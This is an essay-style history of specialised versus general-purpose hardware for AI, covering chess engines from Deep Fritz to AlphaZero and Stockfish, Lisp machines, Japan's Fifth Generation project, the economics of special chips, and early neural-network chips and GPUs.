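In late 2006 Deep Fritz, a multiprocessor version of Fritz, beat the world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, by 4 to 2 (ChessBase, 2006). The German newspaper Jungle World reported that the program came on a DVD and ran on a computer with two Intel Core 2 Duo processors and four gigabytes of memory, and that Deep Blue had been about 25 times faster. Uldrich (2006), in *The Investor vs. the Machine*, gave Deep Fritz's speed as 8 million positions a second. It had drawn 4–4 with Kramnik in 2002, when its speed was 2.7 million positions a second.

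The conditions of the 2006 match favoured Kramnik in some ways. Friedel (2022), in *Thirty years! Happy Birthday Fritz (6.1)*, recalls that Kramnik received the program months in advance to look for weaknesses and could watch its screen while it played prepared opening moves. Kramnik lost the second game by overlooking a checkmate in one move, but he would still have lost the match by 3½ to 2½ if he had drawn that game. Deep Fritz was not the best program available. *Rybka's immortal game* describes about 650 test games in which a rival program, Rybka, scored 65% against the ordinary version of Fritz, a lead of roughly 100 rating points.

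Friedel reports, with a photograph of the screen, that during the second game Deep Fritz had reached a depth of 18 plies in 28 seconds at 9.46 million positions a second, or about 265 million positions. Deep Blue examined up to 40 billion positions for a move, and its ordinary search stopped at around 12 plies. At the usual sixfold growth per ply, searching six plies deeper would have required Deep Blue to examine nearly 47,000 times as many positions. The comparison is rough, because Deep Fritz had only one playable move and a forced position is quicker to search. Even so, a program could reach that depth with so few positions only by abandoning most lines early.

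*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how Stockfish, a free chess program that first appeared in 2008, limits its search. In one test, the program lets a player skip a turn. If the player's position is still too good for the opponent to allow, the program stops searching there, because a real move would almost certainly make the position even better. Stockfish also ranks moves by how promising they look and searches the lowest-ranked ones less deeply.

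These shortcuts can fail. Skipping a turn gives wrong results in positions where every legal move worsens the player's position, so the program has to estimate when such positions are likely. Programmers test whether a shortcut is worth its mistakes by playing thousands of games, which is easy in software but was impossible with Deep Blue's finished chips.

### Modern programs on old computers

McCarthy had claimed that champion-level chess needed far less computation than Deep Blue used. *Measuring hardware overhang*, a 2020 experiment, tested a similar claim with Stockfish 8, a chess program from 2016. The experiment ran 10,000 matches between Stockfish and copies slowed by a limit on how many positions they could search, and included older programs to calibrate the ratings. Old speed tests then showed which computers could have searched that many positions in the time allowed in Deep Blue's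 match.

Stockfish needed about 68 million instructions a second to play at Kasparov's rating of 2850. A PC with a 100 MHz Intel 486 processor, on sale in 1994, could execute 70 million. Moravec estimated that Deep Blue's circuits did the work of 3 trillion instructions a second, about 45,000 times as many as Stockfish needed.

The experimenter put the error in the speed estimates at less than 50%, which hardly matters for a ratio this large. A more serious limitation is that the ratings came from games between programs, whereas Kasparov was good at finding a particular machine's weaknesses. The slowed copies of Stockfish also kept a modern amount of memory. Even so, there was a margin for error, since Stockfish would have played at a rating of about 3000 on a common 1997 desktop computer.

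Moravec supposed that Kasparov applied a thirtieth of his brain's power to chess. By the same reasoning, an even match with the 486 would put that share below a millionth.

Stockfish would therefore have made chess chips unnecessary in 1997, had it existed. Rebel 6, one of the strongest PC programs of the 1990s, was rated 2415 on a 90 MHz Pentium, more than 400 points below Kasparov. Stockfish's developers relied on a volume of testing that was impossible in 1997. Since 2013, volunteers have lent them computers to test each proposed change over tens of thousands of games, using more than 20,900 years of processor time in total. Deep Blue's chips made up for a lack of knowledge about search, which programmers acquired later, largely by experimenting on cheap general-purpose processors.

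The same experimenter tried the reverse test in *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021). Rebel 6 on a modern computer lost all 1,000 of its games against Stockfish, so the gap was too wide to measure. A second test compared Stockfish 3, from 2013, with Stockfish 13, from 2021. The older version needed about 32 times as much computing to play equally well, while a good desktop processor had become only about eight times faster in those years. Giving Stockfish 3 the eightfold increase closed 30% to 50% of the rating gap, depending on the rating list used, and better software accounted for the rest. All the games were played at 30 seconds or less, so the shares might differ in slower chess.

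### AlphaZero

All these programs judged positions using rules that people had written. In December 2017 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced AlphaZero, which learned to judge positions by playing against itself. Silver and colleagues used the same method for chess, shogi and Go, and gave the program only the rules of each game.

AlphaZero's neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and a value, which predicts the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. AlphaZero then searches ahead from the current position, one line of play at a time. The search favours moves to which the network gives a high probability, that have led to good positions so far, and that it has not tried often. When it reaches a new position, the network estimates that position's value, and the search averages the estimate into the value of every position along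 the line. During training, AlphaZero repeated this process 800 times before each move.

The search usually finds better moves than the network's first guess, so its choices can serve as lessons. After each game, training adjusts the network's weights, θ, to reduce the quantity

*l* = (*z* − *v*)² − **π** · log **p** + *c*‖θ‖²

The first term is large when the predicted value *v* was far from the result *z*. The second is large when the network gave a low probability to moves that the search probabilities **π** favoured. The third, scaled by a constant *c*, discourages very large weights. The improved network then guides the searches in the next games, which produce better training data.

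Averaging was an unusual choice for chess, where the best programs had used alpha-beta search for at least forty years. Silver and colleagues suggest that averaging suits neural networks, whose evaluations of a position are occasionally badly wrong. Minimax always picks the highest or lowest score, so it tends to carry the worst errors to the top of the tree, while averaging lets errors cancel out.

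AlphaZero's training depended on Google's TPUs. For each game it learned, 5,000 first-generation TPUs played the practice games and 64 second-generation TPUs adjusted the network's weights. Chess training took nine hours and 44 million games, which a single TPU would have needed about five years to play. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours.

For the final matches, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs. Each match lasted 100 games, and each side had one minute per move.

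| | Chess | Shogi | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent | Stockfish 8 | Elmo | AlphaGo Zero, after three days' training |
| AlphaZero's training time | 9 hours | 12 hours | 34 hours |
| Won, drawn, lost | 28, 72, 0 | 90, 2, 8 | 60, 0, 40 |
| AlphaZero's positions per second | 80,000 | 40,000 | Not given |
| Opponent's positions per second | 70 million | 35 million | Not given |

AlphaZero searched about 900 times fewer positions per second than Stockfish and 2,500 times fewer than Deep Blue. When programs evaluate positions so differently, their search speeds don't show which is stronger. Of AlphaZero's results in chess, shogi and Go, the Go result is the least impressive, because the version of AlphaGo Zero it beat had been trained for far less time than the full version.

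### The dispute over hardware

Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected to the conditions of the chess match. Stockfish ran on 64 processor threads but had only one gigabyte of memory for recording positions it had already searched. It searched over four billion positions in a minute, which left about a quarter of a byte for each. The fixed minute per move also stopped it from saving time for difficult decisions.

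The memory probably mattered little, since *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* puts the effect of memory size at a few rating points, while AlphaZero's score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100. DeepMind also answered the objections in *Science* in 2018, with a 1,000-game match in which Stockfish had 32 gigabytes of memory and three hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move. AlphaZero won 155 games and lost six.

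Better settings could not have made the two computers equivalent. Four TPUs do far more arithmetic per second than the processors Stockfish used, but most of it is matrix multiplication, which Stockfish 8 could not use. AlphaZero had a large advantage in arithmetic but a large disadvantage in the number of positions searched. The match showed that a learned program on an accelerator could beat the best handwritten program on general-purpose processors, but it could not show how much of the result was due to the learning and how much to the chips.

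Later results suggest that the chips mattered more for training than for play. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. *Measuring hardware overhang* estimates that it would reach a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a mid-1990s PC processor, although Stockfish 8 needed only half as much computing for the same rating. By this estimate, a 1990s computer could have beaten Kasparov with a network of this kind, but nobody then could have run the tens of millions of games needed to train it.

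### One method for three games

Deep Blue's circuits were designed for chess moves, whereas a TPU has no circuits specific to any game. DeepMind could therefore switch AlphaZero from chess to shogi without changing the hardware. It also kept the same network design and nearly all the same settings. The main exception was how often AlphaZero tried random moves in training, which depended on how many legal moves a game usually offers.

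Chess was a harder test for AlphaZero than it may appear, because DeepMind used a type of network better suited to Go. Go's rules are the same all over the board, and rotating a pattern doesn't change its meaning. In chess, pawns move only forwards, castling differs on the two sides, and a queen can cross the board in one move. *Learning to Play* (2026), a book on games and machine learning, calls AlphaZero the first program to show that game-playing software could be both general and strong.

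AlphaZero's generality was in its training method. DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, and the chess network could not play shogi. To play a fourth game, AlphaZero would have needed that game's rules and another training run.

AlphaZero also needed perfect knowledge of a game's rules to work out what would follow from each move, recognise the end of a game and score the result. Its designers arranged the network's input to match the grid of the board. In most tasks outside games, nobody can supply exact rules for what happens next or an indisputable score at the end, and a learner cannot practise 44 million times in nine hours. AlphaZero was much closer to general machine intelligence than Deep Blue, but it could only learn tasks that people had already described completely.

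### A neural network for ordinary processors

Stockfish caught up without accelerators. Stockfish 11, still using handwritten scoring rules, was 150 rating points stronger than the version AlphaZero had beaten in 2017. Its developers estimated that on an ordinary four-core processor, this version could match the human champion with a thousandth of the thinking time. Leela Chess Zero, usually run on GPUs, was a close rival and beat Stockfish in two finals of the main computer championship in 2019 and 2020.

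In September 2020 Stockfish 12 adopted a type of neural network that Yu Nasu had invented two years earlier for shogi programs on CPUs. This "efficiently updatable neural network" takes as input a long list of yes-or-no entries, each recording whether a certain piece stands on a certain square relative to the king. A typical move changes only a few entries, so the program saves time by keeping the results of the first and largest layer, subtracting the numbers for the piece's old square and adding those for its new one. The later layers are small and use low-precision whole numbers, which a CPU can process several at a time.

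AlphaZero's network is too large to run on a CPU at anything near Stockfish's speed. Nasu's design gives up some of that network's accuracy in evaluating positions so that alpha-beta search can still examine millions of them a second. Stockfish 12, which adopted the design, won ten times as many pairs of games as it lost against Stockfish 11. The developers later removed all the handwritten scoring rules. By Stockfish 16.1 they were using the eighth version of the network's design, and users received each new version as a download.

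The gains have continued without new hardware. Stockfish's developers say version 17 analyses games at least six times faster than version 14 at about the same quality. Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, is up to 44 points stronger than its predecessor. Stockfish has won every season of the main computer championship since late 2020, and its rating is about 3650, although ratings from computer games are not strictly comparable with human ones.

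Stockfish still misjudges some positions. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* shows a blocked position in which White has extra pieces but no way to break through. A human beginner can see that it is a draw, but Stockfish scores it as a win for White, and Leela Chess Zero does no better on such positions.

General language models can now play chess at Stockfish's level, regardless of how well they play unaided. A model that works as an agent can start Stockfish on an ordinary CPU, give it the position and play the move it returns.

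## Lisp machines and the Fifth Generation project

Deep Blue's engineers designed circuits for one game, but from the 1970s other engineers built computers to suit a theory of intelligence, hoping to make progress on any subject. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, proposed in 1976 that general intelligence consists of manipulating symbols. A symbol stands for a thing or an idea, and a program combines symbols by rules such as "if the patient has a fever and a stiff neck, suspect meningitis". If Newell and Simon were right, a computer that processed symbols faster would bring general machine intelligence closer.

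In the 1980s, companies sold expert systems, programs containing hundreds or thousands of rules collected from specialists. American researchers mostly wrote their AI programs in the language Lisp, while a Japanese government project chose logic programming. Both groups built specialised hardware.

### A computer for Lisp

John McCarthy designed Lisp in the late 1950s. It stores both data and programs as lists, so one program can build or rewrite another. A variable can hold a number at one moment and a list the next, which suits researchers who don't yet know what their program will need. The drawback is that the computer has to check the types of its values before almost every operation.

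Tom Knight, Richard Greenblatt and Jack Holloway began work on a new computer for AI research in the summer of 1974, according to Knight's thesis, *Implementation of a List Processing Machine*. Their laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology used a PDP-10, a large computer that many people shared. According to the *LISP Machine Progress Report* of 1977, the PDP-10's 18-bit addresses limited programs to about 262,000 words of memory, too few for big Lisp programs. The new machine had 24-bit addresses, enough for 64 times as many words, and served one person at a time.

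The Lisp machine also stored Lisp programs more compactly than the PDP-10. *Symbolics, Inc* (Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues) reproduces Knight's example of a short program for multiplying a series of whole numbers, which took 576 bits on the PDP-10 and 160 on the Lisp machine. But a large memory and a computer dedicated to one user would have helped any big program, and ordinary workstations soon offered both.

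The MIT team described its first processor as "very unspecialized". Most of the support for Lisp was in microcode, a layer of small programs inside a processor that defines its instructions. Microcode was easier to change than circuits. The team expected a commercial version of the complete machine to cost about $80,000.

### What the circuits did

People from the MIT laboratory founded Symbolics in 1980, and it became the best-known manufacturer of Lisp machines. Greenblatt started a rival, Lisp Machines Inc. (LMI), and Xerox and Texas Instruments also entered the market. *Symbolics Architecture* (Moon, 1987) explains how the Symbolics 3600 family did more of the work in hardware.

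Each word of memory in a 3600 carried a tag, a few bits that recorded whether the word held a whole number, the address of a list, or another kind of data. When the machine executed an add instruction, one circuit added the two words as if both were whole numbers while another checked their tags. If both were whole numbers, the addition took one clock cycle. Otherwise, the machine discarded the sum and microcode took over, for example to convert a whole number into a fraction. An ordinary processor needed extra instructions to separate and test the tags, unless the programmer turned the checks off and accepted the risk of wrong answers. Moon estimated that tags increased the memory a machine needed by 10% and the disk space it needed by 11%.

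The tags also helped the machine reclaim memory. Lisp programs constantly create objects without explicitly freeing them, so a garbage collector has to find the objects that nothing refers to any more and free their space. It must distinguish addresses from numbers that look like addresses, which the tags made easy. In *Garbage Collection in a Large Lisp System*, Moon described a collector that worked in small steps so the user did not have to wait for it. It concentrated on short-lived objects, where it was likely to recover the most space. When the system moved an object, it could leave a specially tagged word at the old address to redirect the program to the new one.

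Lisp programs consist of many small functions that call one another. Each call needs space for its inputs and temporary results, which the computer adds to the top of a stack and removes when the function finishes. The 3600 kept the top of the stack in a fast memory of 1,024 words, which could supply two values and store a result in every clock cycle. If this memory filled up, the machine moved the oldest part of the stack to main memory. Calling a function with one input and returning from it took fewer than 20 cycles. Moon considered fast calls important because programmers who find function calls slow avoid them and write code that is harder to maintain.

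The special circuits in Lisp machines sped up text editors written in Lisp as readily as expert systems, and the Symbolics 3600 could also run programs in Fortran and Ada. The circuits contained no knowledge or rules of reasoning, and people connected them with intelligence because they believed Lisp was well suited to producing it.

### How ordinary computers caught up

Moon compared computers at the same clock speed to isolate the effect of their design. On Boyer, a small theorem-proving test in Lisp, a Symbolics 3640 with all its error checks on was 2.1 times as fast as a Motorola 68020 without them. Sun and other companies used the 68020 in workstations. But Moon had estimated the 68020's time at 10 MHz from a test at 16 MHz. Compared with the 68020 at 16 MHz, the 3640 was only about 1.3 times as fast.

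Moon conceded that ordinary processors would always be "a couple of years ahead" in speed and price because they had a larger market. Processor performance was then growing by about half each year, so a two-year lead meant a performance difference of a factor of about 2.3, enough to cancel the advantage of the Symbolics design. But Moon argued that the processor usually made up less than a quarter of a system's cost, and that software for Lisp machines would also stay a couple of years ahead.

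By the end of 1987, Lisp machines had lost their hardware advantage. GigaMos Systems' *Gabriel Benchmarks*, an internal table from the company that took over LMI's business, lists Boyer test times of 12.0 seconds for the original Symbolics 3600, 6.6 for a Sun 3/260 and 3.4 for the newer Sun 4/260. Programmers had declared the type of every variable in the Sun programs, doing by hand some of the work that tags did on a Lisp machine.

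Between 1987 and 1989, Richard Acuff of Stanford's Knowledge Systems Laboratory ran two larger programs on 22 Lisp systems, each set up as a researcher would normally use it. One was SOAR, a general problem-solving program, which had to solve a sliding-tile puzzle. The other was the core of BB1, which reasoned by adding items to a shared store and retrieving them.

| Machine | Type | SOAR, seconds | BB1, seconds | Preparing SOAR to run, seconds |
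|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Instruments Explorer II Plus | Lisp machine | 62 | 17 | 78 |
| Sun 4/260 | Workstation | 58 | 56 | 307 |
| Compaq 386 | Personal computer | 126 | 47 | 386 |
| Symbolics 3645 | Lisp machine | 193 | 111 | 252 |

The Explorer II Plus, a newer Lisp machine, could still match or beat a Sun. It also compiled code about four times faster, which helped programmers who changed their programs often. But a personal computer had overtaken the Symbolics machine. Early commercial Lisp machines cost up to $150,000, whereas the Compaq 386 had gone on sale in 1986 for about $6,500, not including the extra memory that Lisp required. By the end of the decade, customers could buy a Lisp processor on a $10,000 board for an Apple Macintosh.

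Manufacturers had sold only about 7,000 Lisp machines by 1988. Dan Weinreb, a founder of Symbolics, recalled in a piece quoted by lemonodor (2007) that workstation companies shared a growing stock of Unix software and benefited from faster and faster chips from Intel, Motorola and IBM. Symbolics was slow to admit that its advantage had shrunk. "We believed our own 'dogma' even as it became less true," Weinreb wrote. Symbolics' product revenue fell from $101.6 million in 1986 to $55.6 million in 1988, and the company later filed for bankruptcy.

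Graylin and colleagues put more of the blame on management. Symbolics had no agreed goal and tried to make everything itself, from chips to email software. Part of the fall in sales coincided with the end of American missile-defence funding, which had paid for many expert systems. Poor management may explain why Symbolics reacted late, but LMI, Xerox and Texas Instruments also gave up on Lisp machines, which suggests a cause outside any one company.

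### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In 1982 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry began a ten-year project to build a fifth generation of computers. The first four generations had used vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and very large integrated circuits. The fifth would have the new purpose of reasoning from stored knowledge, translating between languages and conversing with its users. The ministry set up a research institute, ICOT, under Kazuhiro Fuchi, and spent more than $400 million.

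ICOT based its work on logic programming, in which a programmer states facts and rules and the computer works out what follows. One rule might be that X is a grandparent of Z if X is a parent of Y and Y is a parent of Z. Given a list of parents, the computer can find Ann's grandparents by matching the rule against the list. Each such step is a logical inference. Computers of the early 1980s performed tens of thousands of inferences a second, and ICOT aimed for between 100 million and a billion, using about a thousand processors at once.

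ICOT's first machine, a single-user workstation, performed about 30,000 inferences a second. By 1992 the project had built five kinds of parallel machine. One, PIM/m, had 256 processors that each reached about 600,000 inferences a second on a simple test, for a combined peak of about 150 million. That peak exceeded the lower target, but real programs ran more slowly because processors had to wait for one another.

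Parallel operation also changed the language. Prolog, the best-known logic language, tries one rule and goes back to try another if the first fails. Coordinating hundreds of processors in such a search is hard, so ICOT's language KL1 picked one applicable rule and discarded the rest. This made programs easier to run in parallel, but programmers who needed a search had to write it themselves, and ICOT gave up part of the automatic reasoning that made logic programming attractive for AI.

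Edward Feigenbaum and Pamela McCorduck warned in *The Fifth Generation* (1983) that Japan might take the lead in computing, and Britain started its own research programme that year. J. Marshall Unger, a specialist in Japanese writing, argued in 1987 that the Japanese project's real motive was the difficulty of handling Japanese script on Western computers. In June 1992 a *New York Times* headline called the project Japan's "lost generation". Japanese computer companies showed little interest in its machines, and the ministry offered the software free to anyone.

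Fuchi defended the project as basic research that had produced working parallel machines and trained many researchers. A theorem prover running on PIM/m also settled several open questions about quasigroups, which are tables in which every symbol appears exactly once in each row and column. Fuchi's defence is fair to the engineering, but the project had promised machines that could converse and translate, and did not come close to building them.

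### Cheaper chips or an incomplete theory

Customers stopped buying Lisp machines because chips became cheaper, which also explains what happened to ICOT's hardware. In a 1990 thesis at Berkeley, Peter Van Roy showed that a good compiler could make some Prolog programs run about as fast as C programs on standard processors. After 1992, ICOT's researchers wrote software to translate KL1 into C so that their programs could run on any Unix computer.

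Researchers still had fast symbol processing after the loss of special hardware. SOAR ran more than three times faster on the Sun than on the Symbolics machine, and ordinary computers later became thousands of times faster. Expert systems did the same narrow jobs faster but did not become more general, which suggests that speed was not the main obstacle. The Fifth Generation project is clearer evidence of this, because its hardware reached the lower speed target without producing the promised abilities.

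A person had to write each rule of an expert system, and experts could not state much of what they knew. Nobody can list the rules for recognising a face. A medical program with rules about infections will accept a date of birth in the future unless somebody adds a rule against it. Douglas Lenat thought the remedy was to write down enough common sense. His project Cyc, which began in 1984, collected millions of statements over several decades without producing general machine intelligence.

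Neural networks also disappointed in the 1980s, even on chips built for them, so a failure in that decade does not prove a theory wrong. Better evidence is that as computing became cheap, neural networks gained abilities that nobody had programmed, while symbolic programs mostly did not. Programs that manipulate symbols by exact rules still check mathematical proofs, so the symbolic theory was useful but incomplete. It did not adequately explain how a machine could acquire knowledge without a person writing it down.

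Lisp machines probably did little to keep researchers from pursuing other theories. They were universal computers, and the MIT team reported that it could write and correct new programs much faster than on the PDP-10. Their users had large memories and personal computers years before most other programmers. The manufacturers, who had designed processors for a small market, lost the most from the mistaken bet.

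### When a special chip is worth building

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, developed an economic model of this sort of bet. A buyer can spend a sum of money on one special chip, whose performance *P*<sub>s</sub> stays constant, or on a series of universal chips over *T* years. The first universal chip has performance *P*<sub>u</sub>, and performance improves by a fraction λ each year. The special chip is the better choice if it does more computing over the whole period:

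*P*<sub>s</sub>*T* ≥ ∫<sub>0</sub><sup>*T*</sup> *P*<sub>u</sub>*e*<sup>*rt*</sup> d*t*, where *r* = ln(1 + λ)

Working out the integral and dividing by *P*<sub>u</sub>*T* gives the speed-up that the special chip needs:

*P*<sub>s</sub>/*P*<sub>u</sub> ≥ (*e*<sup>*rT*</sup> − 1)/(*rT*)

The right-hand side is the average performance of the universal chips over the period, compared with their performance at the start.

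The length of the period depends on how much more the special chip costs:

*T* = (*m*/2)(1 + *F*/κ*N*)

Here *m* is the four years for which a buyer keeps a universal chip, *F* is the $30 million fixed cost of developing a special chip, κ is the $50 it costs to make each one, and *N* is the number made. Thompson and Spanuth assume that a universal chip costs $100, made up of $50 to make it and $50 in fixed costs. If a company makes a million special chips, each costs $80, including $30 of fixed costs, and that $80 would pay for 3.2 years of universal chips. Universal chips that improve by 48% a year average twice their initial performance over 3.2 years, so a special chip that is twice as fast just breaks even.

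Thompson and Spanuth took their two rates of improvement from official US price statistics, which show performance per dollar rising by 48% a year in 2000–2004 and by 8% a year in 2008–2013. The catch-up times in the table follow from these rates.

| Initial speed-up | Chips needed at 48% a year | Chips needed at 8% a year | Time for universal chips to catch up at 48% | Time to catch up at 8% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
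| 2 times | 1,000,000 | 81,000 | 1.8 years | 9 years |
| 10 times | 167,000 | 27,000 | 5.9 years | 30 years |
| 100 times | 83,000 | 15,000 | 12 years | 60 years |

Lisp machines had a few thousand customers and at most a twofold performance lead over competitors that improved by about 50% each year. Their makers spent less on development than the model assumes, but their prospects still look very poor under the model.

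The cost of rewriting software raises the break-even volumes further. Thompson and Spanuth estimate this cost at $11 a line, so a program of 100,000 lines adds about $1 million to the fixed costs. Microsoft Office, with about 45 million lines, would add about $500 million. Once a company has rewritten its programs for a special chip, the cost of rewriting them again discourages it from going back.

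The break-even volumes are less reliable than the general tendency. If 15,000 special chips are made, each costs as much as about 20 universal ones, so *T* comes to 82 years, and nobody keeps a chip that long. A buyer could purchase 20 universal chips, run them side by side and replace them after four years. If the buyer replaced the special chip just as often, it would be the better purchase whenever its speed-up exceeded the price ratio. On the same cost figures, it would break even at about 3,000 chips for a hundredfold speed-up and 200,000 for a twofold one. The rate at which universal chips improve would not affect these volumes, but it matters when a special design has to stay in use through several generations of universal chips, as happened to the Lisp machines.

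Economists also dispute the figure of 8%. David Byrne, Stephen Oliner and Daniel Sichel argued in 2017 that the official index had become misleading because Intel had stopped cutting the prices of its older chips. They estimated that quality-adjusted processor prices fell by 42% a year from 2009 to 2013, while the official index showed a fall of 6% a year. Annual gains on a standard speed test fell from 52% before 2005 to 22% afterwards, which suggests a milder slowdown. At 22% a year, a twofold lead lasts about three and a half years.

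### Fast and slow lanes

Thompson and Spanuth expected a self-reinforcing decline in universal processors. As progress slowed, more users would switch to special chips. That would leave fewer customers to pay for the next universal processor and slow progress further. Computing would then divide into a "fast lane" of applications with special chips and a "slow lane" of applications left on universal processors.

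They placed deep learning, the training of large neural networks, in the fast lane. Databases, for example, were in the slow lane, because transactions arrive unpredictably and often have to wait for one another. A bank cannot approve two $100 withdrawals in parallel from an account that holds $125. Climate modellers' calculations might suit special hardware, but there were too few modellers to pay for it. Other users might be numerous enough but unable to organise a joint order. Cloud companies could help them by buying special chips and renting them out.

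The 2021 version of *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology* also extended the trend in factory costs. If it continued, by some time between 2026 and 2032 there would be room for only one manufacturer of the most advanced chips. Thompson and Spanuth did not expect this to happen, but used the projection to argue that manufacturers would soon have to release new generations of chips much more slowly.

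Events since 2021 have confirmed Thompson and Spanuth's view that some applications would move into a "fast lane" of specialised chips. AI chips have improved rapidly and attracted enormous investment. Several cloud companies have designed their own, and smaller users rent them, as Thompson and Spanuth suggested. Bank transactions, however, still run mainly on CPUs.

In at least one product line, general-purpose processors have improved faster than the 8% a year in the model. AMD's largest server processor had 64 cores, or separate processing units, in March 2021 and 192 in October 2024, while the list price rose from $7,890 to $14,813. Cores per dollar therefore grew by about 14% a year, and each core could also do more work per clock cycle. However, extra cores do not help a program that has to work in sequence.

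Chipmaking slowed less than Thompson and Spanuth feared. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC began mass production of 2-nanometre chips in late 2025, with Samsung and Intel still competing, although many of the experts they interviewed in 2018 had doubted that going beyond 7 nanometres would be worthwhile. The makers of AI chips became some of the biggest customers of the newest factories, which also make CPUs, whereas Thompson and Spanuth had expected specialised chips to draw money away from general-purpose ones and often to use older factories.

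The line between specialised and general-purpose chips has also blurred. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* pointed out in 2019 that manufacturers could put both kinds of circuit on one chip, as Nvidia had done by adding matrix units to its GPUs. Intel added similar units to its server CPUs in 2023. These circuits speed up neural networks but do little for most symbolic programs, which follow chains of addresses through memory and branch unpredictably, much as Lisp programs did in the 1980s.

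## Graphics chips and the revival of neural networks

Neural networks were the main rival to the symbolic programs of the 1980s, and they had special hardware too. A list by SIGARCH, a society of computer architects, includes neural-network chips from Intel, Siemens, Philips and IBM, but none of these chips lasted. Neural networks became the leading method in AI only after 2012, running on graphics processing units that Nvidia had developed for video games.

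### The arithmetic of one layer

A neural network consists of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. Suppose a layer has 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs. To produce one output, the layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, which takes 1,000 multiplications and about 1,000 additions. All 1,000 outputs therefore take about 2 million operations. The layer then applies a simple function to each output, such as replacing negative numbers with zero, but this adds only about 1,000 operations, so more than 99.9% of the work is multiplying and adding.

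The weights form a matrix, a table with 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns. If the network processes 100 images together, their inputs form a second matrix, and multiplying the two takes about 200 million operations. Grouping the images reduces memory traffic, because the chip can fetch each weight once and use it 100 times. Training takes about three times as much arithmetic, because backpropagation, the standard method, requires about two more matrix multiplications per layer to work out how each weight contributed to the network's error.

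CPUs were slow at training neural networks. *Using GPUs for Machine Learning Algorithms* (Steinkraus, Buck and Simard, 2005) describes a network trained to recognise handwritten digits, with 784 inputs, one for each pixel, and 1,000 units in its middle layer. An ordinary program on a 3 GHz Pentium 4 processed 89 images a second. Each image needed about 2.4 million multiply-and-add steps, so the processor completed one step every 14 clock cycles, although its circuits could do more than one per cycle. The weights took up about 3 megabytes, six times the size of the processor's fast on-chip memory, so it had to keep fetching them from slower memory.

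### Neural-network chips before the GPU

LeCun (2019) recalls in *Deep Learning Hardware* that Bell Laboratories spent a decade building neural-network chips. The first, in 1986, was a grid of 144 tiny resistors. The current through a resistor equals the voltage across it multiplied by its conductance, and currents add up where wires meet, so the grid calculated weighted sums without digital arithmetic. But nobody could change the weights once the chip was made.

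A later chip, ANNA, stored its weights as electric charge and could load new ones from memory. Bell Labs built it for convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, using the same few weights at every position. ANNA ran a digit-recognition network in about a millisecond, roughly 500 times faster than the best workstations of the time, with similar accuracy. At its peak speed, ANNA could process 4 million connections per millisecond, so the network's 130,000 connections used only about 3% of its arithmetic capacity.

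Within two years of ANNA, reprogrammable chips called FPGAs could run the same kind of network just as fast. Bell Labs eventually dropped ANNA in favour of software on digital signal processors, programmable chips for tasks such as processing sound. By the late 1990s, LeCun's system was reading between 10% and 20% of all US bank cheques without a special chip.

ANNA was an unusual analogue design for one kind of network, but more flexible chips also failed. *CNAPS* (Hammerstrom and Tahara, 1991) presented a programmable digital chip from the American company Adaptive Solutions. The chip had 64 simple processors, each with a small memory for weights, and all carried out the same instruction at once on different data. With 8-bit weights, one chip could perform 1.6 billion multiply-and-add steps a second. By the company's own figures, four chips trained a network about 150 times faster than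 a Cray 2 supercomputer.

Speeding up the network did not necessarily speed up the whole program. Suppose a neural network takes up a fraction *p* of a program's running time, and a special chip makes that part *s* times faster. By Amdahl's law, the speed-up of the whole program is

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

If a chip speeds up only the work that takes 80% of a program's running time, the program can become at most five times faster, however fast the chip is. UC Berkeley's *Construction of a Connectionist Network Supercomputer* (1997) describes how a team planning a neural-network machine faced this limit. Speech recognition programs spent much of their time on tasks outside the neural network, such as cleaning up the sound and assembling words. The team therefore designed a more general processor, T0, which could speed up those tasks too.

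In *A Survey Of Bio-Inspired And Other Alternative Architectures* (2007), Hammerstrom wrote that off-the-shelf processors had won out over these chips partly because of Amdahl's law and partly because off-the-shelf processors had more uses, larger sales and more software. Steinkraus and colleagues wrote that machine-learning hardware was usually expensive, unreliable and poorly documented, and became obsolete within a few years.

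LeCun draws the stronger conclusion that specialised hardware does not enable new methods. The Berkeley project is a partial counterexample. It gave each of its speech researchers a T0 system, which let them train networks with millions of weights and test new ideas much faster. But T0 was among the least specialised of these machines. Faster chips also could not have made up for the shortage of training data, because before the internet, large labelled datasets existed for only a few tasks.

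### How a GPU works

To draw one frame of a video game, a computer may have to calculate the colours of a million pixels. It follows the same steps for each pixel with different data, and can usually calculate each one independently of the others. A GPU therefore has many simple arithmetic units that work in groups. The units in a group carry out the same instruction together and share the circuits that fetch and decode it.

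Raina, Madhavan and Ng (2009), in *Large-scale Deep Unsupervised Learning using Graphics Processors*, explain that a GPU devotes more of its transistors to arithmetic than a CPU does, and fewer to storing recent data and controlling the order of work. Nvidia's GTX 280, from 2008, had 240 processing units. According to *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, a typical GPU runs at about a third of a CPU's clock speed but does about 100 times as many calculations per cycle. It can also move five to ten times as much data at once, although each piece takes longer to arrive. The GPU works on other calculations while it waits, which makes up for the delays only if there are plenty of other calculations to do.

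Early graphics chips could produce only the visual effects built into them. From 2001, game developers could write small programs called pixel shaders to calculate each pixel's colour, which let them create more realistic water, skin and shadows. The games industry thus paid for some of the flexibility that neural networks later needed.

Steinkraus and colleagues used pixel shaders for training by expressing the calculation as drawing operations. They stored the weights and inputs as images, then had the card draw a rectangle whose "colours" were the results. One pixel's program could not use the result for another pixel, so the card had to compute weighted sums by multiplying the numbers in one pass and adding them up in several more. Training the network took about twenty different shaders.

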